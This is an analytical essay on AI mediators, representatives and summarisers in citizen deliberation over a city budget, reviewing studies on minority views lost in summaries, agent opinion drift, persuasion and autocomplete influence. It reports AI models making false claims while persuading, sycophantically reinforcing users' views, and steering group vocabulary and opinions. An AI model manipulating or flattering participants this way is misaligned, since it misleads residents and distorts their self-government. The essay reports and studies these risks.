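The demand that partners answer to each other may be too strict, because voters don't have to explain themselves either. *What Will You Tell Them When They Ask You?* (2026) describes ordinary citizens' formal unaccountability as a feature of democracy since classical Athens and part of what makes a system democratic. No official can punish the resident for her vote, but her neighbours can still ask for her reasons, and she has to live with the result. The argument therefore depends more on having to live under the law than on formal accountability.

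An engineer from another city doesn't meet that condition because she doesn't live under the budget, but nobody thinks her evidence spoils the deliberation. The residents treat her as a witness, weighing her evidence but giving her no say in the decision. A contributor agent could have the same role if a person were accountable for what it said.

Naming that person isn't enough for accountability. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* describes an official who uses software to choose between job candidates but is too poorly trained to know that it is unsuitable for the post. She has no meaningful control over the software, so the paper doesn't count this as accountability. The same problem arises with an AI representative. The nurse lives under the budget, and her agent in a sense borrows her standing. She could answer for the agent, but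 only if she knows what it has said.

The best argument for giving an AI its own voice is that it could speak for those who cannot speak for themselves, such as the people who will depend on the flood wall in 2100. Habermas would have doubted that an AI could do this. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) explains his distinction between reasoning by oneself and justifying something to the people it affects, who can dispute it. Habermas, quoted in Blunden (2003), requires each person to test a norm "from the perspective of his own understanding of himself and of the world". A simulated resident of 2100 has no such perspective, so its approval of the wall would mean very little.

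The objections an AI predicts could still be useful. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* describes a proposal by Levine and colleagues that AI should anticipate the counterarguments of affected people. The paper treats this as a soft version of Habermas's programme that can coexist with real discussion, and reports that current simulations fall short on contested ethical questions. An imperfect list of objections may be better than none for the residents of 2100, who cannot be consulted, but the city can invite the people who live in the village downstream.

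### Deciding for people who were not there

Lafont would object even if all the participants were human and argued brilliantly, because the rest of the city would still have to defer to them blindly. In her sense, people defer blindly when they have no reason to expect the decision to match the one they would have made after considering the issue with the relevant information. She describes arrangements that require this as anti-democratic shortcuts, because they bypass deliberation among citizens.

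Lafont doesn't object to delegation, or to voters who know little about an issue. Under this definition, voters defer blindly if they pick a candidate by tossing a coin, but not if they pick one because they share the candidate's values. A resident who accepts whatever the majority of a citizens' assembly decides is in much the same position as the coin-tosser, because if the assembly split, she has no more reason to think the majority shares her values than to think the minority does.

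Lafont argues that citizens govern themselves only if they can come to endorse the laws as their own, and that blind deference prevents this. As she writes, "You may blindly obey decisions but you cannot blindly make them your own." To make a decision their own, people have to know why it is right, because different reasons commit them to different things. If the city builds the flood wall because every home deserves protection, a poor district upstream has a claim to the next one, but it has no such claim if the city builds the wall because riverside property is valuable.

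Accuracy doesn't answer this objection. Lafont argues that a citizen who defers to a procedure because it is likely to reach correct conclusions is still deferring blindly, since a correct decision may conflict with her values. Even if Hyperchat's forecasts were consistently excellent, that would give an absent resident no reason to regard its budget as her own. Being free to withdraw consent isn't enough either. Lafont points out that people who authorise a dictator don't live in a democracy just because they can change their minds later.

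AI representatives do surprisingly well by her definition. If an agent has interviewed the nurse and usually gets her views right, the nurse has some reason to expect it to argue as she would, and less reason to trust 150 strangers chosen by lot. But her agent is only one of many, and she has no such assurance about the statement they produce together.

Supporters of AI can reply that almost everyone is excluded now, since officials draft the budget and a few dozen councillors pass it. Lafont's distinction weakens this reply, because residents who chose a councillor for her views had a reason to expect her decisions to match their own. Walgrave and colleagues found that politicians often misjudge public opinion, which suggests that this expectation is often mistaken, but Lafont argues that a mistaken expectation doesn't make the residents' trust blind. Handing the budget to a mixed deliberation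 would include 1,000 more people but give everyone else less reason to expect a decision they could agree with.

Fishkin thinks a society in which nearly everyone deliberates would be best, but that a small forum with a direct effect on decisions is a reasonable second best until mass deliberation is realistic. Lafont answers that giving power to a few people moves a society further from participation. She would instead use the forums to inform everyone else, for instance by publishing the main reasons for and against a proposal before a referendum.

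Even this can go wrong if people follow the recommendation without reading the reasons. In her example, passive voters who follow an assembly raise support for a proposal from 65% to 80%. This makes the proposal look far more popular than it is and hurts those still campaigning against it.

### Which roles the objections reach

| Objection | Roles of AI it applies to | Does it apply without AI? |
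|---|---|---|
| People stop arguing with each other | Mediators that people use alone, representatives, simulated participants | Yes, to written consultations |
| Agreement may be only in the wording | Any AI that drafts or selects a group statement | Yes, when a facilitator drafts |
| Organisations lose influence | All | Yes, to most citizens' assemblies |
| An AI has no standing | Simulated participants, and contributor agents if people treat them as members | No |
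| Absent people must defer blindly | All, if the result binds people who took no part | Yes |

The objections about organisations and blind deference apply whatever role the AI plays, because they concern what a government does with the result. Removing the AI wouldn't answer them, but letting organisations take part and presenting the reasons to the whole city might.

The other three mostly don't apply to relay agents, because people in linked rooms still argue with one another and the agent has no position of its own. They apply more when the software also computes the group's answer, because people may then never have agreed on anything in particular.

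The objections are also compatible with the kind of help that Enríquez and colleagues favour. If an AI translates for a resident who speaks little English, she can argue with her neighbours herself.

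## Do people's views survive machine summaries and drafts?

Suppose the night-shift nurse writes that she will lose her job without the 5 a.m. bus. An AI that condenses her comment and 999 others can lose her view in four ways. It might leave out the bus. It might soften her point, turning the threat to her job into a wish for "better early transport". It might group her with office workers who want the same bus because parking is expensive, so that cheaper parking would seem to solve her problem. Or it might replace what people wrote with its own usual answer, such as a "balanced transport strategy" that no resident asked for.

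The nurse can spot an omission by checking whether the summary mentions her bus. False merging is harder to notice, because the summary puts her on the right side and gets only her reason wrong. Replacement can go entirely unnoticed, because a model's usual answer tends to be sensible and many residents may approve of it.

### Minority opinions in summaries

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tests whether AI summaries omit people's views. The researchers collected 3,000 opinions from Americans on ten questions and had language models summarise them. Another 4,500 people wrote their own opinions and rated how well a summary captured them. The researchers trained a small model to predict such ratings, then used it to score summaries by 18 language models on a scale from 0 to 1.

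To study minorities, the researchers asked 1,000 people about tariffs and 1,000 about how AI is changing their lives. Each person also said whether their opinion differed from that of most Americans. Every model's summaries captured the views of self-described minorities less well than those of other participants, scoring up to 0.08 lower on tariffs and about 0.02 lower on AI. Between randomly chosen groups, scores differed by only 0.001 to 0.002. A gap of 0.08 corresponds to about two thirds of a point on the five-point scale participants used, and is about as large as the difference in overall score between the best and worst of the 18 models.

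The researchers also used software to find opinions with unusual content, and the summaries represented most of these less well too. Few of these opinions came from people who thought they were in a minority. People who did think so often wrote hesitantly, while someone who argued that tariffs could restart conversations about race did not know that this view was rare. Asking residents whether they feel overlooked would therefore miss many of the people whose views a summary is likely to represent poorly.

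The size of these gaps is uncertain, because the trained judge's scores correlated with people's own ratings at only about 0.48, compared with about 0.20 for the best general-purpose model. Some gap is unavoidable, since a short text can't hold 1,000 opinions. But the bias may come partly from summarising once, without giving anyone a chance to object. According to Tessler and colleagues, the Habermas Machine gave minorities more than their proportional weight after people had criticised its first draft.

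### Do people recognise themselves?

The people who rated those summaries had not written any of the opinions in them. Researchers often ask readers whether a summary seems representative, but less often ask the people whose opinions it summarizes.

Yan, Krupnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Public Perceptions of Public Participation in Local Government*, tested a tool named VoicesView on 72 residents of Ann Arbor and Seattle. It finds ten comments on an issue from city council meetings and summarises them, linking every statement in the summary to its source comments and to video of the speakers. After using it, 62% of participants agreed that the commenters spoke up for issues they cared about, compared with 49% before. The share who felt that local government heard their own voice rose from 28% to 46%.

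The study had no comparison group, so taking the same survey twice might explain some of the change. The larger problem is that the tool gave participants no new influence over the council, and their belief that commenters could influence it did not change. People can evidently feel more heard without being better represented. Yan and colleagues didn't ask the commenters whether the summaries were fair to them.

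### Many reasons for one position

Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Disagree*, gave four language models 1,260 public comments on a US rule about which foods shops must stock if they accept food-assistance benefits. The models correctly identified whether a comment supported or opposed the rule 93% to 96% of the time. But all four named the same theme as the main argument for only 1.4% of comments. For 78%, they named three or four different themes between them.

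A convenience-store worker objected that the rule would make the shop stock perishable food that would spoil. One model labelled this objection as inventory waste, another as the burden on small stores, and two as the effect on small businesses. These labels could lead to different remedies. An official worried about waste might lower the required quantities, while one worried about small businesses might offer them a subsidy.

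Giving the models a list of 17 categories written by experts raised full agreement to 30%. But they chose the same category as a human reader only 41% to 70% of the time, depending on the model. Najera and colleagues argue that such a list suppresses disagreement without resolving it, because a comment that makes three points still has to go into one category.

Disagreement between models means that a model's accuracy about who is for or against a proposal is weak evidence that it has their reasons right. A city that switched to another company's model could get a different account of what its residents care about. The disagreement doesn't prove that any model is wrong, since many comments support several readings. The study also covered only one technical rule. Najera and colleagues suggest running several models, keeping all their labels, and sending human readers to the comments on which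 they differ. They tried this with one reader and 40 comments. After seeing the models' labels, the reader revised 21 of their own, and nine of the revised labels expressed an idea that no model had initially proposed.

Vague drafting creates the opposite problem, because everyone agrees too soon. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* describes an experiment in which AI agents speaking for invented people drafted rules for swarms of AI agents. All 1,000 deliberations ended at the earliest possible round because the agents already agreed. The agents did disagree when the researchers made them divide a fixed budget instead. To check whether a draft has softened people's views, a city could start by requiring the draft to include amounts.

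### When AI agents talk to each other

If residents send AI representatives, a model rewords their views in every round, and small distortions can build up. Taubenfeld and colleagues found an early example in *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates* (2024). They staged debates between a Republican agent, a Democrat agent and an agent with no assigned politics, whose answers they took to reflect the model's own leaning. When the model leaned towards one side, the agent on the other side tended to shift towards that view. The agents moved towards the model's leaning even without the third agent. In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), Republican agents shifted more than Democrat ones.

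Groups of agents can also develop a bias that no member has. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* credits this finding to Ashery and colleagues (2025). If it holds for AI representatives, a city could check every agent separately, find no bias, and still get a biased result.

Newer models differ a great deal in whether their agents keep assigned views during discussion. *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte, 2026) tested five models by giving groups of ten agents firm positions for or against subsidies for electric cars. The agents answered the same six questions after each of 20 rounds. Without communication, every agent kept to its assigned side, whichever model it ran on. When the agents talked to each other, those running on GPT-4.1 stayed in two camps, and the camp in favour of subsidies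 became more extreme, moving from 0.67 to 0.91 on a scale from −1 to 1. With Claude Opus 5, only 60% of agents finished on the side where they started.

Changing sides isn't a fault in itself, but every model got the same instructions, so whether the nurse's agent kept supporting her bus could depend on which company's model it used. The experiment had only a few runs, covered only two economic issues and described each agent in a single sentence. An agent with notes from a long interview might hold its position better.

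Other work suggests that agents' starting views may hardly matter. In a standard model of how groups reach consensus, named after the statistician Morris DeGroot, each member's next opinion is a weighted average of everybody's current opinions:

*x*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = Σⱼ *a*ᵢⱼ *x*ⱼ(*t*),

where *a*ᵢⱼ is the weight that member *i* gives to member *j*. If the group converges, it ends at a weighted average of the opinions it started with. Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, found that AI agents usually did reach consensus, but not the one that this model predicts. Where they ended up depended strongly on the topic and the model's biases, and was largely insensitive to where they began. In other words, *F*(*v*) stayed much the same when *v* changed, which is a failure of responsiveness. The researchers measured opinions by sentiment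 analysis, which can mistake a positive tone for support, so the result needs checking with a better measure. It fits with the finding that *Habermolt* agents sounded more alike when they had not interviewed their users about the topic.

Agreement among agents also doesn't show that they are right. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) simulated populations of up to 10,000 agents, and those built on four of the eight models confidently adopted false claims.

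Deliberations can lose facts as well as opinions. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) split the important facts about an issue among several AI agents and recorded which ones they still mentioned after three rounds. On news topics, groups using GPT-4.1 retained about 27% to 32% of the facts, compared with 62% to 65% for Gemini 3 and about 70% for Qwen 3.5. This measure may exaggerate the loss, because it counts a fact as missing if no agent repeats it in the last round, and agents, like people, may not repeat facts they have already taken into account. But if the drafting model reads only the final round, facts could still be lost. For example, a grant that would pay for half of a flood wall could drop out of a budget discussion without anyone having rejected it.

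### A guarantee for groups that are large enough

Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, try to use mathematical proof to prevent views from being left out. Their method produces a slate, a short list of statements that may contradict each other, instead of looking for one statement that everybody can accept. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* described it in 2025 as the only method of its kind with a provable guarantee of representation.

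Suppose 100 residents are to get a slate of five statements. Each statement should then represent 20 people. If 42 residents want housing first, 30 want the flood wall, 20 want the early buses and eight want parks, the method works as follows:

1. Find the statement that some 20 of the remaining people would rate most highly, judging each possible 20 by its least satisfied member.
2. Add it to the slate and set aside the 20 people who rate it highest.
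3. Repeat until the slate has five statements.

Housing has more than 40 supporters, so it gets two statements, and the flood wall and the buses get one each. The 20 people left over are two supporters of housing, ten of the flood wall and all eight of parks, and the last statement has to suit them.

Fish and colleagues call their guarantee balanced justified representation. Let *n* be the number of people, *k* the number of statements, *u*ᵢ(*α*) the rating that person *i* would give statement *α*, and *ω*(*i*) the statement that represents person *i*. Each statement represents *n*/*k* people, give or take rounding. The guarantee rules out any group *S* of at least *n*/*k* people for whom some statement *α*, on the slate or not, and some rating *θ* satisfy

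*u*ᵢ(*α*) ≥ *θ* and *u*ᵢ(*ω*(*i*)) < *θ* for every *i* in *S*.

So if all 20 bus supporters would give the same statement the top rating, at least one of them must have a statement that she rates just as highly. If the 20 think exactly alike, the others will like her statement too, and the slate includes their view. But the other 19 could still be disappointed if their views only overlap with hers. The eight park supporters have no such guarantee, because they are fewer than 20.

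With a single statement, *n*/*k* is 100, so only a group containing every resident has a claim. A statement that puts housing first and leaves out the flood wall would satisfy the guarantee even if 30 people hated it. So would a statement that one resident loved and 99 hated, because the guarantee fails only if all 100 could be better off. The slate needs at least four statements, which lowers the threshold to 25, to give a like-minded minority of 30 a claim. A mediator that writes a single statement may still include the minority's view, but this guarantee doesn't require it.

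### What the guarantee assumes

The proof assumes that a language model can predict exactly how every person would rate any statement, and can find the best of all the statements it might write. In practice, GPT-4o's predictions were off by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale. When Fish and colleagues compared pairs of ratings that differed, the model put them in the right order 87% of the time.

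Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, worked out how much protection survives such errors. Suppose that no predicted rating is off by more than *β* points. Suppose also that the model's statements win at least a fraction *γ* of the supporters that the best possible statement would win. If the model makes no other errors, a slower version of the method guarantees that

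- a group has a claim once it is 1/*γ* times the usual size, and
- at least one member gets a statement within 2*β* points of what the group could have had.

If *β* is 1 and *γ* is 0.8, the bus supporters need 25 people instead of 20, and the best-served member may be two points worse off than she could have been. Boehmer and colleagues proved that no method relying on such predictions can avoid this 2*β* loss in the worst case. The average error of 0.93 doesn't mean that *β* is near 1, because *β* is the largest error and some predictions must have been further off than the average.

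Fish and colleagues tested their method on opinions about abortion. They made a slate of five statements from the answers of 100 Americans, then showed it to 100 others and assigned 20 of them to each statement so that the overall fit was as good as possible. In the second group, 84 said their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". A slate that GPT-4o wrote from a single prompt did almost as well, with 78. Like the people who rated the summaries in 2025, the second group was judging text made from other people's words.

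Boehmer and colleagues also tested a slate written by a model that knew only the topic and the word limit. On reviews of an obesity drug, this slate scored 3.15 out of 6, compared with 2.75 for a slate from one prompt that included all the reviews and 3.39 for the researchers' own method. On suggestions for improving the city of Bowling Green, Kentucky, the slate written without seeing any of the suggestions scored lowest, at 2.54, compared with 3.54 for the researchers' method. GPT-4o estimated these scores, so they are rough, but they suggest that a model can sometimes satisfy people by guessing what such people usually think, and that this works less well when the answers depend on local knowledge.

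A city could check the slate with real votes instead of trusting the predictions. Fish and colleagues propose that participants vote on each other's statements as well as on the slate, and that organisers reject the slate if any participant's statement reveals a group with an unmet claim. Nobody has yet reported trying this. Even a perfect slate would show the council only that 20 residents need the early buses, and someone would still have to decide whether to pay for them.

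### Tracing and disputing a text

A resident may also want to know how her need for a bus became "better early transport". The simplest help is to link each clause to the comments behind it, as VoicesView does. A reader who doubts a sentence can then watch the speaker and catch an invented claim. The links don't help her find omissions, though, because they lead only to the comments the summary used. VoicesView chose its ten comments on each issue from 647 in Ann Arbor and 1,292 in Seattle.

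Finding omissions requires links in the other direction, from every comment to the clauses that reflect it. Zaghouani's blueprint, *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, includes links in both directions. Software would measure how close in meaning each group of similar comments is to the draft, and flag any group that scores below 0.7. In his invented example, 12 of 200 participants ask for wheelchair-accessible vehicles, but the draft mentions only "inclusive design", so their group scores 0.52. One of the 12 disputes the clause and picks a better wording from three alternatives.

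Similar wording can still hide a softened claim, since most software rates "needs the bus" and "would like the bus" as close in meaning. Zaghouani's test, which rewrites a clause with one contribution left out, might reveal the softening. But if 40 residents make the same point, removing any one of their contributions changes nothing, so each would appear to have had no influence. Organisers would need to remove all 40 at once. They would also need to run the original version several times, because a language model's wording varies between runs even when the input is the same.

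Zaghouani would let each participant challenge about 3 + 2(1 − *p*) clauses per round, where *p* is the share of participants who hold similar views. The 12 participants would get 4.9 challenges each, only about one more than the 3.8 for each member of a 60% majority. The group would have to reconsider a whole text if perhaps 20% of active participants, or 40 people, objected, so the 12 could not force this alone.

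Nobody has tested these rules. Most Habermolt users never corrected their agents, so a right to dispute a text may protect few people unless the software also alerts them when the text seems to leave out their views.

### Maps instead of summaries

A group can also use an argument map instead of a summary. The map shows each question, the possible answers, and the reasons for and against each answer. The nurse's job and the office workers' parking costs would appear as separate reasons under "Should the city keep the 5 a.m. bus?", so neither would have to be cut to make the text read more smoothly.

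*Guided Sensemaking* (Bhatia, Parent and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which AI agents question people as they write, then place people's arguments on a shared map, linked to the people who wrote them. Bhatia and colleagues have not yet tested their design, but researchers have tried some of its parts. An earlier discussion system by Ito and colleagues, which the paper cites, used such a map to guide its prompts and led to fuller discussions and more satisfied users.

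A map makes omission and softening easier to notice, but the software that builds it still merges claims it classifies as near-duplicates, so it could combine the nurse's claim with the office workers'. A map of 1,000 people's arguments would also be hard to read, and most councillors would probably ask for a summary of it.

### An experiment that could settle the question

Zaghouani proposes comparing five conditions: human facilitators, an AI mediator without safeguards, one with links, one with challenges, and one with both. He estimates that the study would cost $11,000 to $15,000 in total with 150 people in each condition. That is cheap, but the groups would be too small to study people with minority views, since a view held by 6% of people would have about nine supporters in each condition.

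A better version would recruit extra people with uncommon views and give everyone a real decision to make. Participants would first write down their position and their main reason for it. For each minority view, the researchers would then use the same process to produce two texts, one from all the contributions and one that left out that minority's. Members of the minority would see both texts, unlabelled, and choose the one that represented them better. If they chose the text that included their contributions only half the time, as they would by guessing, their view would not have survived. The researchers would also ask them whether the text gave their own reason, to detect views that had been wrongly merged.

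The researchers should also include a control draft, written by a model that had read no contributions. If minorities recognised their views in the AI mediator's texts as often as in human facilitators', and participants clearly preferred both to the control draft, the city would have good grounds for letting an AI write the first draft. If the control draft did just as well, residents' approval would show only that they found the model's usual answer agreeable.

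## Do people still form their own views?

A summary can capture a resident's view perfectly and still be worth little if an AI talked her into that view an hour earlier. Suppose she arrives wanting a flood wall, spends the evening in a room with a contributor agent, and leaves wanting housing. Deliberation is supposed to change minds, so the change alone doesn't show that she has lost any autonomy. For the same reason, the shifts in preferred budgets in the 746-person experiment on AI representatives can't show whether people changed their minds for good reasons.

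### Telling persuasion from steering

Four questions help to separate the two:

- Were the claims that changed her mind true?
- Did she know that an AI was influencing her, and on whose behalf?
- Could she have resisted, by checking the claims or arguing back?
- Would she still endorse her new view once she knew how she came to hold it?

The last question applies Christman's account of autonomy. No single answer is enough to show that a participant formed her own view. An AI agent can mislead her with true claims if it leaves out the ones on the other side. People also tend to defend opinions they already hold, so she might endorse the change in her view whatever she learned about how it happened.

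Conversations without AI often do badly on these questions too, since neighbours repeat false rumours and don't always disclose a personal interest, such as owning land by the river.

### What makes AI persuasive

The largest experiments on AI persuasion involved tens of thousands of people in the United Kingdom. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) instructed 19 language models to argue for set positions on 707 political issues, in more than 91,000 conversations. Compared with a control group, people in the average condition moved 9.4 points towards the AI's position on a 100-point scale.

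Telling a model to concentrate on information made it 27% more persuasive than telling it only to be as persuasive as it could, while appeals to people's moral values did worse than that basic instruction. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point on average. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found no clear advantage for tailored messages in the United States.

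When told to use facts, one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than ten otherwise, but the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. The false claims seem to be a by-product of making so many claims, because a model told to invent information became less accurate but no more persuasive. This is mildly good news for organisers, since it suggests that an agent could stick to the truth without becoming less informative.

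A year later, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled people in four experiments. In total, 6,923 participants had 18,978 text conversations. The human persuaders included world debating champions, who chose the issues, prepared for hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Persuader | Average change in opinion, in points out of 100 |
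|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after practising against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI held to human speed and message length | about 9.7 |
| AI without limits | 13 to 14 |

The AI's advantage came from volume. It answered in under a second with about 294 words, while a debater took 95 seconds to write 54. Without limits, it made about 37 checkable claims in a typical 14-minute conversation. When limited to human speed and length, it made about 12 claims and did no better than the coached debaters.

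Whether this counts as persuasion by reasons depends on why making many claims works, which Hackenburg and colleagues can't yet tell. A longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular resident, who would then be responding to a reason. Or people may respond to the length of the list, which they take as a sign that the case is strong, rather than to any reason in it.

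Most of the effect fades. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of it remained after a month. In September 2026, researchers followed up with 2,782 people from the newer experiments, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect on them had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to an undetectable level. This is less reassuring if a city votes on the night of the discussion, when the effect is strongest.

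These experiments measured what AI does when told to persuade someone one-on-one. A contributor agent has different instructions, and the other people in the room can contradict it. The results are therefore better evidence of what a property developer could achieve by secretly changing an agent's instructions than of what an honest agent does. Limiting the agent's speed and message length would help, but the city might still have the equivalent of a championship debater in each of its 200 rooms, all running on the same model.

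### Can people notice the influence and resist it?

People in the 2026 experiments were poor at noticing when a persuader made false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (r = 0.05) with whether the listener felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. Listeners' feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with false claims as with true ones. Residents therefore can't be expected to catch errors during the discussion, and somebody else has to check what the agent tells them.

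Telling people that a message was written by AI doesn't seem to help much either. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which such labels did not make messages less persuasive. A stronger warning can have some effect. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked with ChatGPT about an economic belief they held but most economists reject, such as the benefits of rent control. Some first read that the model's training data favoured the party they opposed, and saw a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive with one of that party's leaders. This warning reduced the AI's persuasive effect by 28%, and people who saw it wrote more and argued back more.

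This shows that people can resist an AI's influence, though most of that influence remained despite the warning. But people who resist an AI are not necessarily judging well. The warning was about politics, not the quality of the AI's evidence, and it made people more likely to keep a belief that most economists consider mistaken. Similarly, a resident who learned that a rival party's donor had paid for the contributor agent might reject a correct figure about flood risk.

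Warning people about an AI's errors may help them reject its incorrect suggestions. In medical experiments, people followed fewer incorrect suggestions when researchers stressed how often the AI was wrong instead of how often it was right (Vicente and Matute, 2026, *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*). A city could do the same by publishing its agent's error rate on local questions.

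### Writing with an opinionated assistant

An AI can also influence people without arguing with them. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an early experiment in which more than 1,500 people wrote about whether social media is good for society. Those whose writing assistant favoured one side were twice as likely as people without an assistant to write a paragraph agreeing with that side.

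*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) extended this to questions such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons, in two experiments with 2,582 people. When someone typed "In my view", the assistant might offer to finish the sentence with an argument against the death penalty. People's opinions moved almost half a point towards the AI's on a five-point scale, according to *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a March 2026 Science News report on the published version. This included people who had accepted none of the AI's suggestions.

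About three quarters of the people with an assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced, and a disclaimer that the AI could make mistakes didn't protect them from its influence. This influence is poorly disclosed and hard to resist, since people can hardly argue with something they haven't noticed. This is a particular risk when an AI helps residents write the opinions that a mediator will later summarise, because the mediator could then accurately report views that came from the assistant.

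AI writing help can also mislead readers. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) reports five studies in which 2,939 people wrote paragraphs about politics with and without AI help. The help distorted readers' impressions of the writers and of the writers' opinions. In a deliberation, participants might then respond to an opinion that the writer doesn't quite hold.

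Not all writing help changes people's views. The politeness assistant that Argyle and colleagues tested in 2023 did not change people's policy positions, perhaps because it worked on tone and left the arguments to the writer, whereas the autocomplete tool supplied them. The chatbot that improved group discussions by helping people reflect beforehand also left the content to them.

These results suggest that people should write down what they think before any AI offers them words. Mor Naaman, who worked on the autocomplete study, does this himself so that he knows the initial idea is his own.

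### When AI agents join the group

People in groups also copy each other, even when no one has given them a reason. Research on whether they copy machines is mixed. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) describes one experiment in which people didn't conform to robots that merely stated an opinion, and another, with a different set-up, in which they did. It also describes a study in which a robot influenced people more by persuading another agent in front of them than by addressing them directly. If that finding holds, two agents that agree with each other in front of residents might be more persuasive than either alone.

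Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, tested how the proportion of AI agents in a group affects consensus. Players described the same abstract shape over 40 rounds. In each round they had a new, anonymous partner, whose description they saw afterwards. The researchers measured how similar the descriptions had become by the end.

| Share of AI agents in the group | Agreement compared with an all-human group |
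|---|---|
| 12.5% | 8% higher |
| 33.3% | 23% lower |
| 50% | 15% lower |
| 75% | about 4% higher |

Groups with few agents and groups with many both reached strong agreement, but groups led by humans saw a rabbit sitting down, while those led by agents settled on words like "triangle" and "asymmetrical". Agents started with similar descriptions because they shared a model, and they changed them less than people did. Even when only a third of the players were agents, they contributed 61% of the words in the final vocabulary. People at first resisted wording from partners they took for AI, then gradually adopted it as it became the norm.

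A room of five residents with a relay agent and a contributor agent is 29% AI, close to the proportion at which agreement was weakest. The comparison is loose, since relay agents pass on human points and people have far more reason to care about a budget than about a shape. But the change in vocabulary resembles what could happen to the nurse if everyone around her began to say "transport equity" when she meant the 5 a.m. bus.

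Designers have some control over how much AI agents influence a group's ideas. When Chen and colleagues told the agents to adopt more of their partners' wording, the groups agreed about as strongly as before, and the agents had less influence on the ideas behind the words. Telling the agents to stick to their own wording increased their influence and weakened agreement.

Some people may not realise that an agent is present. *The Social Blindspot in Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) examines undetected AI teammates in groups of three. The human members chatted for ten minutes without knowing that any of the others might be AI. Clearly labelling every agent would at least give people the same chance to be suspicious as the players in the shape game had.

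### Flattery

Language models also tend to agree with the person they are talking to, which AI researchers call sycophancy. Enríquez and colleagues cite research suggesting that this amplifies extreme views. In the budget discussion, an agreeable contributor agent might argue for housing in a room that favours housing and for the flood wall in a room that favours the wall, which would leave people in both rooms more certain than when they began.

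Studies that look only for changes of mind would miss this influence, because each resident would leave with the opinion she brought, even though the agent had deprived her of a reason to reconsider. Chatbots that help people reflect carry a similar risk. Shutaro Aoyama, who helped develop such a tool in Japan, worries about "ventriloquism with good UX" (user experience), in which the tool could turn someone's half-formed thoughts into a coherent position and present it as her own.

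AI does not have to agree with participants. ChatGPT argued against people's economic beliefs when DiGiuseppe and Robison instructed it to, and Hyperchat's matching engine is designed to send each room arguments against its prevailing opinion. Organisers can set up AI this way, but participants who enjoy having their views confirmed may not like it.

### Seven capacities that deliberation might build

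So far the question has been whether a person's view on one issue is her own. DemocracyNext, a research institute that promotes citizens' assemblies, is concerned with whether she will be able to form her own views in future. In *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026) argue that an assembly exercises seven civic capacities as well as producing recommendations. They compare these capacities to muscles because they think practice strengthens them and disuse weakens them.

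| Capacity | AI that could strengthen it | AI that could replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reflection | Asks people what they value before they meet | Infers their position from data about them |
| Reasoning | Turns a long briefing into a podcast or video | Weighs the competing arguments for them |
| Dialogue | Translates speech as people talk | Writes their contributions |
| Vulnerability, or sharing feelings and tolerating conflict | Points out an objection the group has passed over | Softens harsh words before anyone hears them |
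| Collaboration | Drafts a summary for the group to revise | Presents a finished summary as what the group said |
| Imagination | Finds earlier attempts at similar problems | Describes the future for them |
| Facilitation | Privately prompts a novice facilitator | Decides who speaks and when |

The complexity scientist David Krakauer distinguishes between complementary and competitive tools. A tool is complementary if people keep the skill after losing the tool, as people who trained on an abacus can still do arithmetic without one. It is competitive if the skill declines. Researchers could test this, but Chwalisz and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has done so for many of these tools, so they mostly reason about which kind each is likely to be.

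They accept some automation. They think people lose almost nothing when AI transcribes or translates, and that a first summary may be worth the loss if the group goes on to question it. In Esch-sur-Alzette, Luxembourg, a 40-person assembly deliberated in seven languages, and each member received a facilitator-reviewed summary in their own language. They object most to AI that takes over making sense of a discussion, which one facilitator called "the heart of the process". They apply the same standard to human facilitators, who can also leave a group no better able to run its own meetings.

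Chwalisz and colleagues expect 50 people meeting over many weekends to get more practice than 1,000 people in one short online session. That is probably true for each person, but society might gain more from giving many people a little practice than from giving a few people a lot. Their claim that AI representatives remove every chance to exercise these capacities also assumes that the person would otherwise have attended. The nurse would have been at work, so her AI representative takes no practice away from her unless she starts skipping meetings she could have attended because she has it.

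### What is known about losing skills

The best evidence that AI help can weaken people's abilities comes from arithmetic and reading. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people. In the first, people solved fraction problems with or without an AI assistant. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems. People who had used the AI solved 57% of these, compared with 74% for those who had worked alone. The AI users also skipped nearly twice as many.

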